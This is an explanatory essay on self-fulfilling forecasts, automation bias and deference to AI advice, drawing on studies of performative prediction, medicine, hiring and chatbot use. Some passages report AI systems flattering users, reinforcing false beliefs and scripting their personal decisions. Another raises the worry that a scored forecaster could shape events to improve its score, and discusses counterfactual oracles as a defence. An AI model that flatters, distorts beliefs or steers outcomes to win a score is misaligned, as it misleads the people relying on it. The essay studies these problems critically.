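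When a forecast changes the outcome, the Brier score can reward dishonesty. In the hoarding town, the accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.25. Publishing 0 per cent leaves the true risk at 10 per cent, and publishing 100 per cent raises it to 90 per cent, but both have a better expected score of 0.10. If drivers hoarded slightly more, so that the risk was 0.1 + 0.85p, publishing 100 per cent and causing a panic would get the best expected score, 0.05.

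### Retraining on the results

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this problem for machine learning. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

The usual theory assumes that a model's cases come from a fixed distribution, so that each kind of case and outcome stays equally common whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution that results when people act on its predictions, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a single case z. The performative risk is the average error (E) on the cases the model has helped to create:

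PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings would give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, once people have reacted to it, no other settings would fit the resulting data better. In the hoarding town, a forecast of 50 per cent is stable, because an analyst who studied the weeks with that forecast would also estimate the risk at 50 per cent. The optimal forecasts are 0 and 100 per cent, but neither is stable, because the analyst would correct them to 10 and 90 per cent.

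Developers often deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the outcomes that followed the old model's forecasts. In the hoarding town, repeated retraining would move the forecast from 10 per cent to 18, then 24.4, then 29.5, and gradually towards 50. Each revision corrects a real error but also makes a shortage more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining will settle on a single stable model if

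ε < γ/β

ε limits how far the distribution can shift for a given change in the settings. γ is the least the error measure can curve as the settings change, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For a single probability with a squared error, γ/β is 1. The drivers' hoarding gives an ε of 0.8, which is below 1, so retraining settles down. The paper also proves that stable and optimal models are close together when people react weakly enough, but these drivers react too strongly for that result to help.

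Some reactions make a stable forecast impossible. In a toy example adapted from the paper, a shortage is certain unless the government releases its petrol reserve, which it does whenever the forecast probability of a shortage is at least 50 per cent. The shortage then happens exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Retraining the model will make its forecast switch between 0 and 100 per cent for ever. The 1954 proofs don't apply, because the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast reaches 50 per cent.

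*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may be impossible to find or too hard to compute. It shows that algorithms that keep updating can achieve a form of stability without any assumptions about how people respond. But stability, like optimality, concerns the forecaster's errors, so a town that wants fewer shortages also has to measure the shortages themselves.

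### Accurate and harmful

In medicine, an accurate forecast can lead doctors to withhold a treatment that would have worked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise the hospital to treat fewer of them because of the side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts a worse outlook for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though it would have worked for them.

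But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping. Those who still receive it get the side effects and little or no benefit. The patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, as the model predicted.

An invented example shows how the change affects the model's measured performance. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group live for six months. After the change, 60 and 20 do. A common measure of performance, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though 20 more patients have died.

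"Accurate" in the paper's title refers to this kind of ranking. Checking calibration would have revealed the problem, at least at first, because the model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 per cent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if using it changes no one's outcome. In that case, either the doctors treated patients as they had before, or they changed a treatment that had no effect.

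Retraining would remove that warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration in which a model estimates a 9 per cent chance of survival for patients who have severe lung failure and have had stem-cell transplants. The hospital requires at least a 10 per cent chance before it offers a machine that oxygenates the blood, so these patients don't get it, and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, its estimate falls to 0 per cent. The new estimate is well calibrated, but if the machine has improved in the meantime, nobody will find out that it could have saved some of these patients.

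A model can also look less accurate when people act successfully on its warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is about to suffer a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Staff give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning counts as a false alarm. If enough nurses respond well, the hospital may conclude that the model overestimates the risk and switch it off.

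These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often hospitals harm patients in this way. The theorem also covers only a simple setting, in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. But van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors do use scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

The most reliable check is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen wards or hospitals and compares their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Developers can also build models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would have immediately shown who needed the treatment, but building one requires good evidence about the treatment's effects.

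### Power plays in disguise

The doctors in these examples want to help their patients, but the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more concerned with forecasters who want something for themselves. In her book *Prophecy* (2026), she compares AI companies with the oracles and astrologers whom rulers once consulted. According to *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) in The Philosopher, the lesson she most wants readers to remember is that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

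Véliz starts from the claim that there are no facts about the future. She thinks predictions in public life often work more like instructions, although they sound like descriptions of the world. In the podcast *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she gives the example of a technology executive who sells AI and says that everyone will soon be using it for everything. If people think he is an authority, they buy it for fear of being left behind, and the prediction comes true. She recalls that ancient Rome made it illegal to predict a person's death, because people whose deaths were predicted often ended up murdered. She wants us to take predictions as "invitations for defiance" and ask whether we want the future they describe.

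She also thinks prediction encourages surveillance, because predicting people's lives requires data about them. Ethics Unwrapped quotes her calling the two "partners in crime in the struggle for power".

In a critical review in The Philosopher, Martin Cohen questions Véliz's claim that statements about the future can't be factual, pointing out that two plus two will still be four tomorrow. He notes that she uses statistical predictions herself, such as how few copies most books sell. He is most annoyed by her advice to enjoy the present and lose interest in worldly power. He argues that people trying to stop the bombing of civilians, or to protect wildlife from governments, need some power and have to think about what will happen if they fail.

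Véliz is right that we should ask who benefits from a prediction, especially when believing it would help make it true. The executive gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his prediction. But her general claims go too far. The University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* lists as one of her book's main points that predictions about humans tend to be self-fulfilling. Some are self-defeating, like the blood-pressure warnings, and many have no noticeable effect. She also says in the podcast that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting their field's future, but they did beat the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's review.

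Refusing to forecast has victims too. If the hospital switches off its blood-pressure model, some patients will go into shock because the nurses weren't warned in time to treat them. If the official in the town with the tankers says nothing on the grounds that nobody can know the future, the risk of a shortage stays at 90 per cent. These victims are harder to notice than someone an algorithm rejected for a job, because they have no prediction to complain about.

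Véliz checks the weather forecast and accepts predictions about populations, for example in public health. She objects to predictions about individuals, especially when an employer or a court acts on them, because she thinks they amount to a verdict on someone who hasn't yet had a chance. But the blood-pressure warning is also a prediction about an individual. It seems to matter more whether people use the prediction to help that person or to refuse them something.

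### Predicting individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a more detailed case against predictive optimization, their name for decision-making that relies on machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual. Their standard example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Companies sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the paper argues that the systems share flaws that technical fixes rarely cure. It concludes that we should consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

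Two of their objections are already familiar. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and even the best models in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted life outcomes badly.

They also argue that developers often can't measure what they want to predict. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show whom the police arrested. If officers patrol one district much more than another, its residents will look more dangerous even if they behave the same way. More data of the same kind won't correct this, and the predictions may lead police to send still more officers there.

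People also change their behaviour to get a better score. If a lender's model favours people with fewer credit cards, applicants can cancel two cards the week before they apply without becoming any better at repaying the loan. Perdomo and colleagues also treat this as performative prediction.

A defendant should be able to challenge a score, which means somebody has to hear the challenge, understand the system and consider the defendant's circumstances. Doing this properly takes up much of the time the court hoped to save, but a court that doesn't do it is holding people in jail based on a score they can't contest.

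In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues draw on 387 reports, articles and web pages and argue that these problems keep predictive optimization from doing what its sellers promise. This argument is more useful than calling the systems illegitimate, because even a court that doesn't share the paper's view of justice has a reason to object to a product that doesn't work as promised.

People make the same predictions without software. A judge who refuses bail is also guessing what the defendant will do, often from patchy records and a short hearing, and Meehl found that simple formulas usually did at least as well as professionals. If courts gave up algorithms but kept guessing, their decisions could easily get worse. The case against predictive optimization is strongest where nobody has to predict what individuals will do. A school can fill its last places by lottery, and a judge can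 sentence someone for what he did instead of what he might do next. Bail is harder because the law often requires judges to consider what the defendant might do.

### When everyone asks the same system

If Marta turns down the job at the start-up after asking a chatbot about it, the firm will probably survive without her, but if its suppliers, lenders and applicants all ask the same chatbot, the answer could determine whether the firm survives. Although they each ask privately, giving them all the same forecast has much the same effect as publishing it.

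They may also mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose a supplier and an investor both tell Marta that they would give the start-up only a 40 per cent chance, and both got that figure from the same chatbot. She may lower her own estimate because she thinks she has heard two independent opinions, when both rest on a single figure that may have been a guess.

Shared errors can also fall on the same people repeatedly. Véliz worries that this happens to job applicants, because she thinks employers use similar algorithms trained on similar data. If one company's system rejects someone, the others probably will too, and the first company can then cite those rejections as evidence that its prediction was accurate. Her evidence in the podcast is mainly one acquaintance, who is rejected whenever he applies in the normal way but gets excellent offers from senior people who know his work.

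A simple calculation shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten will reject the same good applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system and the same cutoff, the chance is one in five. Each employer would measure the same error rate in both cases, so none would have reason to notice the difference. Real employers fall in between, since they use different products and want different things.

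In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers competing for the same applicants can make worse hires overall if they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm than if they keep their separate, less accurate methods. This can happen even though each employer may gain by switching.

Véliz argues, without measuring the effect, that AI gives everyone the same blind spots and so makes large unexpected disasters more dangerous. If every insurer in a region relies on one flood model that leaves out a weak dam, they could all run short of money in the same week when the dam fails. An insurer using a worse model with different mistakes might still be able to pay claims.

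### Forecasters with nothing to gain

In the hoarding town, a forecaster who wanted a good score had a reason to cause a panic. Some AI safety researchers worry that a very capable AI system could similarly learn to choose its answers for their effect on the world. Scoring a model on forecasts that people have read and acted on might create this incentive, but training it on past events doesn't, because its answers can't change those events.

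Stuart Armstrong proposed solving this with a "counterfactual oracle", which he and Xavier O'Rorke describe in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Each time the system answers a question, a random process decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people read it, and the system gets no score. Occasionally the answer stays hidden until the outcome is known, and then it is scored against that outcome. Since no one acts on an answer that will be scored, the system can't improve its score by influencing anybody. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

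This works surprisingly well in the petrol example, if an unread forecast has the same effect as a forecast of zero. In the hoarding town, the counterfactual oracle would forecast 10 per cent. Publishing that figure would lead to a true risk of 18 per cent, much lower than the 50 per cent that follows the accurate forecast. In the town with the tankers, it would forecast 90 per cent, and the companies' response would bring the risk down to 18 per cent there too. Both forecasts would be wrong about what happened after publication, so they would score poorly on a public leaderboard.

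A drawback of this method is that it has to hide some real answers. If the question is whether a dam will burst, nobody would want to hide the warning just to score it. People who don't get an answer may also ask another AI system, and then the oracle would have to predict the effects of that system's forecast.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader solution, a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing any goals in it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Developers would train it to explain what it observes rather than reward it for getting results. The proposal leaves open whether anyone can build a version as capable as the AI agents companies already sell,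 and whether those companies would want to.

Neither design would stop an honest forecast from doing harm. The drivers hoard because they have read the forecast, whether or not the forecaster wanted them to hoard. Someone still has to decide what to publish, and that person may want to sell a product or win an election.

The official can at least say what her figure assumes. She could announce that the risk is 10 per cent if everyone buys petrol as usual but could reach 90 per cent if everyone fills spare cans. Drivers would then know that a shortage depends mostly on them, though some would probably still fill a can in case the others did.

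## How does using AI as a tool turn into trusting it as an oracle?

A forecast can empty the petrol stations only if drivers act on it without much checking. People come to check a source less, usually without deciding to, as it keeps being right, its answers read well, and checking begins to feel like a waste of time. Eventually they may lose some of the skill needed to check. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

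Psychologists call the result automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without the checking it needs.

### Ten right answers in a row

Marta used her chatbot to repair spreadsheet formulas for months before she asked it about her career. She tested each formula, and they worked. This is some evidence that the chatbot is good with formulas, but a short run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that is wrong one time in five will still get ten answers in a row right about one time in nine.

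*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

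The experiment used no real AI, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health was at stake. It therefore can't show how often radiologists make this mistake at work. It also can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the mistake, because all the radiologists saw them first.

People can also trust a system too much when it gives no warning. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that people search less carefully when they expect a machine to point things out.

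The same incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Warning people about AI may not be enough. In a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

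### People who stop using the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, some of them bad, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

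*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, reported experiments in which people estimated something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise their estimate after receiving advice. People moved further towards the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. National security professionals, who forecast for a living, relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

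The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't seen their algorithm fail. The type of question also matters. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues reviewed 163 studies and concluded that people tend to prefer AI when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't need attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a person. This suggests people will be wary of career advice from a machine, but a chatbot that mentions Marta's savings and children may seem to be giving her individual attention.

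People lose faith in a system after an error only if they see the error. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to ignore the display, because she can compare it with the time the wash finishes. Marta won't know for two years whether the start-up survived, and she may never learn whether she would have been happier at the hospital. Algorithm aversion therefore gives her little protection on these questions, where she most needs it.

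Trusting AI too little can also lead to worse decisions. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the wrong questions, but Sánchez points out that the trial didn't test either explanation. Simply telling people to be more sceptical could make such results worse.

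### Showing the reasoning

Many chatbots now display a "chain of thought", text that the model generates on the way to its answer, or a summary of it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers to test whether seeing this text helps users spot mistakes.

The participants predicted which candidates a company would hire, using ratings of each candidate's education and experience. After twenty candidates, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest effect on the outcome. The researchers told them that the AI never had this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for every correct one. Some saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others saw a short or long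 version of its reasoning.

Once participants had the extra rating, their final decisions matched the AI's recommendation 77.3 per cent of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent with short reasoning and 81.7 per cent with long reasoning. The extra rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 with short reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

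Those losses are fairly small, and participants kept most of the benefit of the extra information. But they were unusually well protected, because they had committed to their own answer and knew exactly what the AI was missing. Marta has to work out for herself that her chatbot doesn't know about the late wages. On the other hand, the hiring task followed an artificial formula, and experts who know their field might resist better. The reasoning also helped in the first half, when the AI had the same information as the participants and was the better judge. It made them agree with the AI slightly more often, which modestly improved their accuracy.

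To explain such effects, Lack and colleagues argue that when a chatbot writes that it is reconsidering an assumption, the text resembles a person thinking, so users start to see the system as able to make judgements. Users defer to it because they also believe that machines are precise and objective, and that AI is cleverer than they are. A chatbot with visible reasoning seems to combine a person's understanding with a computer's reliability. Users may then assume that a system that does one task well can do others, as Marta might if she went from trusting its formulas to trusting its career advice.

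This argument relies on other people's studies and presents no new data. Some of those studies fit it well. In one, several participants saw a medical AI's explanation contradict known facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues also cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. This is weaker evidence of deference, because someone who only wants to know when a pharmacy closes has little reason to click. The experiment with the hiring managers is also inconclusive, because it measured how often people agreed with the AI, not whether they thought of it as a superior mind. They may have found its reasons plausible. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that explanations often make a system seem more reliable even when the explanations are wrong.

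Lack and colleagues conclude that we should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons for their answers. This seems too strong. The written reasons are poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, but they can contain claims that a user can check. If Marta's chatbot says the start-up raised money last year, she can look that up, whereas an answer of "70 per cent" with no reasons gives her no such claim to check.

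### How checking stops paying

Checking an answer is a precaution, so the arithmetic of sandbags applies to it. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability e, a check catches a share d of its errors, an uncaught error costs L, and the check costs C. Checking is worthwhile if

e × d × L > C

Some of the decline in checking is sensible. If a wrong formula would take Marta 100 minutes to repair, and a five-minute check always catches it, she should check as long as the AI is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. If a new version is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, she is right to stop checking.

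But she learns the error rate by checking. Suppose the AI gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong. If she checks them all, she will find all ten errors. If she checks only ten answers, she will probably find one error and miss about nine. If she then counts every answer that caused no visible trouble as correct, she will think the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, which is below her 5 per cent threshold. She will then stop checking altogether, and the AI will appear to make no errors.

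Advice is also harder to check than a formula. Sánchez suggests this explains why AI has improved doctors' performance at finding tumours and growths in images but not at open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked patch on a scan by looking at it, but checking a well-written diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. In the formula, C goes up and d goes down. This is plausible, but Sánchez labels it a hypothesis because no trial in the review tested it. The trials also didn't test the related worry that fluent language itself makes automation bias worse.

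### An oracle that agrees with you

A user may notice a problem when an answer conflicts with what she already thinks. If the answers always match her views, she loses that reason to check them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on this kind of flattery. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who used a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who used a less flattering one, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses as better, trusted the chatbot more, including on moral matters, and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured people's intentions, so it doesn't show whether fewer of them apologised.

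Croesus had to interpret the oracle's answer to conclude that he would win his war, but a flattering chatbot would have told him so directly.

Chatbots can also shift moral judgements when they haven't been told what the user thinks. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, 2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers and then gave their own view. People tended to follow whichever advice they had read, even if they knew that it came from a chatbot. About four in five said they would have made the same judgement without it, which can't be true of all of them. The experiment tested a single answer about an imaginary tram, not months of personal advice, but it suggests that people are poor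 at noticing when a chatbot has influenced them.

### A million and a half conversations

For evidence from ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms:

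- The conversation could distort what the user believes, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user hands moral judgements over to the AI.
- The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each form. Severe ratings were most common for the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two forms were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 conversations daily.

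The overall rates include many conversations about programming, where the problem rarely arises. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. In some of these, people asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its wording almost unchanged, and came back for the next message. Claude also told them how many hours to wait before sending it. In others, people asked whether they were in the wrong and accepted Claude's verdict that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely objected, and had usually asked for the verdict or script themselves.

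The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some who had sent messages Claude wrote came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret taking advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

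Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above it when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings could therefore end up rewarding these conversations. But when the researchers used 360 artificial prompts to test one of the programs that score replies during training, it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies.

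Potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm. For example, someone who lets Claude write a difficult message may get exactly the message she wanted. Claude models also did the rating. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. The study covers one company's product, and people may use others differently.

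The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, which is the biggest limitation for explaining how a tool becomes an oracle. They couldn't tell whether someone who asked Claude to run her love life had started by asking it to proofread an email. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why, and the people giving ratings may have changed.

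### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for detecting these growths. The tool was on some days and off others, so the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

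The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, that fell to 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if the AI caused the fall, the effect could be small or very large.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in the detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in a comment to Science Media Centre UK that also appears in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained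 after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a later reply to critics, they called their work hypothesis-generating, which better describes what this design can support.

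In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but questioned what it meant. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and may put the effort into something else, such as checking that they see the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation", and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a fair point about skills in general, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

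A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI, and 36.3 per cent after. Once adjusted for differences between patients, their results before and after were practically the same.

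Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so AI may encourage a habit of looking less carefully that disappears when doctors stop using it. The Norwegian paper suggests this explanation, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. But the Norwegian trial excluded growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and some of its less experienced doctors performed only a few colonoscopies after they stopped using AI, so it could have missed a modest loss.

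We can't tell from any of this whether Marta will get worse at making decisions if a chatbot makes them for her. A doctor who misses an adenoma has failed at a well-defined task. To test Marta's judgement in the same way, researchers would need decisions with known right answers and would have to compare how well she made them before and after a long period of relying on AI.

### Getting people to check again

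Some designs get people to resume checking the AI's answers by making those answers less convenient to get. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave them out.

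Deciding first means making every decision twice, and it doesn't always work. All the participants in the hiring experiment decided first, and the AI's reasoning still led them to underuse what they knew. Hiding the reasoning would have helped them when they had the extra rating, but would have made them slightly less accurate when they didn't. A chatbot usually can't tell whether its user has extra information.

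Random checks account for errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Marta could pick thirty of the AI's answers at random, check them properly, and estimate its error rate from those alone. If she finds no mistakes, the rate is probably below 10 per cent, because a system that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would pass all thirty checks only about one time in 24. At five minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours. This works for formulas, but she can't check a two-year forecast in five minutes.

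Checking everything an AI does can use up the time it was meant to save. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and increased the cancers they found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If the hospitals went back to the usual two readings for every woman, they would lose most of that saving, and there is no evidence that the screening would be safer.

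To preserve doctors' skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and separate measurements of how well doctors do with and without it. Some diagnoses could be missed during that practice. In one trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, so switching it off could mean missing adenomas in about 14 in every 100 patients. In Norway, where AI didn't help the experienced doctors, switching it off might not lead to any more missed diagnoses.

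It is also unclear whether days without AI are enough. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it, and their detection rate on those days fell. If AI caused the fall, doctors may need practice in which someone tells them what they missed, which would require a second doctor to review the recordings.

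## How can relying on AI be a way of avoiding responsibility?

Most people in the experiments on automation bias wanted the right answer but trusted the wrong source. Other people want an oracle because a choice that seems to come from elsewhere is easier to live with and harder for others to criticise. Philosophers and anthropologists noticed this long before computers could give advice.

### Books, priests and diviners

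In his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant describes how convenient it is to have a book that understands things for him, a pastor who has a conscience for him and a doctor who decides what he should eat. As long as he can pay, he doesn't need to think. He calls this immaturity, and says people are to blame for it when they have enough understanding to think for themselves but lack the courage.

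People can want expert help without being immature in Kant's sense. A doctor may well know more than Kant about food, and Marta knows little about start-ups. Kant's complaint would apply if Marta had read the contract, counted her savings and worked out what she wanted, and then asked a chatbot what to do because deciding frightened her.

In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1945), Sartre describes a student who asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England, but his brother had died in the war and his mother lived only for him. Sartre points out that asking a priest wouldn't have spared him the choice. Some priests collaborated with the Germans and others supported the Resistance, so by choosing a priest he would more or less have chosen the advice. The student also had a fair idea of what Sartre would say,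 which was that he was free and had to choose.

Sartre exaggerates a little, since people often don't know what an adviser will say. Marta may have had no idea whether the chatbot would tell her to go. But she chose to ask a chatbot instead of her sister, and whether to ask anyone else afterward.

In *Divination and Its Social Contexts* (1963), the anthropologist George Park argues that a diviner can, in the eyes of the public, shift responsibility for a decision from the person making it to the heavens, where nobody can reproach anyone for it. Suppose a man wants to move his house away from his brother's. If he just announces this, the brother will want to know what he himself has done wrong. If a diviner finds that the old site is unlucky, the man can move without a quarrel. Park thinks divination regularly removes a source of disorder from social relationships, because people can agree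 on a plan that might otherwise have divided them.

Divination can settle a dispute without anyone lying, and a village may be better off with a poor site than with a feud. But it does so by ending the argument, and sometimes one side deserved to have that argument. Diviners in many societies also named witches, and a woman they accused had no way to challenge the divination. The villagers at least knew that someone had consulted a diviner, whereas people whose insurer or employer consults an algorithm may not know that it exists.

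### The chair and her committee

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) explains more exactly when handing over a decision becomes a way of avoiding responsibility. In its invented example, a university department chair wants to drop phlogiston studies (phlogiston is a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off). She has the power to do it herself, but she wants to avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it. So she hands the curriculum to a committee of people she knows also want to drop it. When supporters of phlogiston studies complain, she replies that the committee made the decision.

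The term "agency laundering" comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a legal business to hide where it came from. Someone launders their agency if five conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some area. The chair is in charge of the curriculum.
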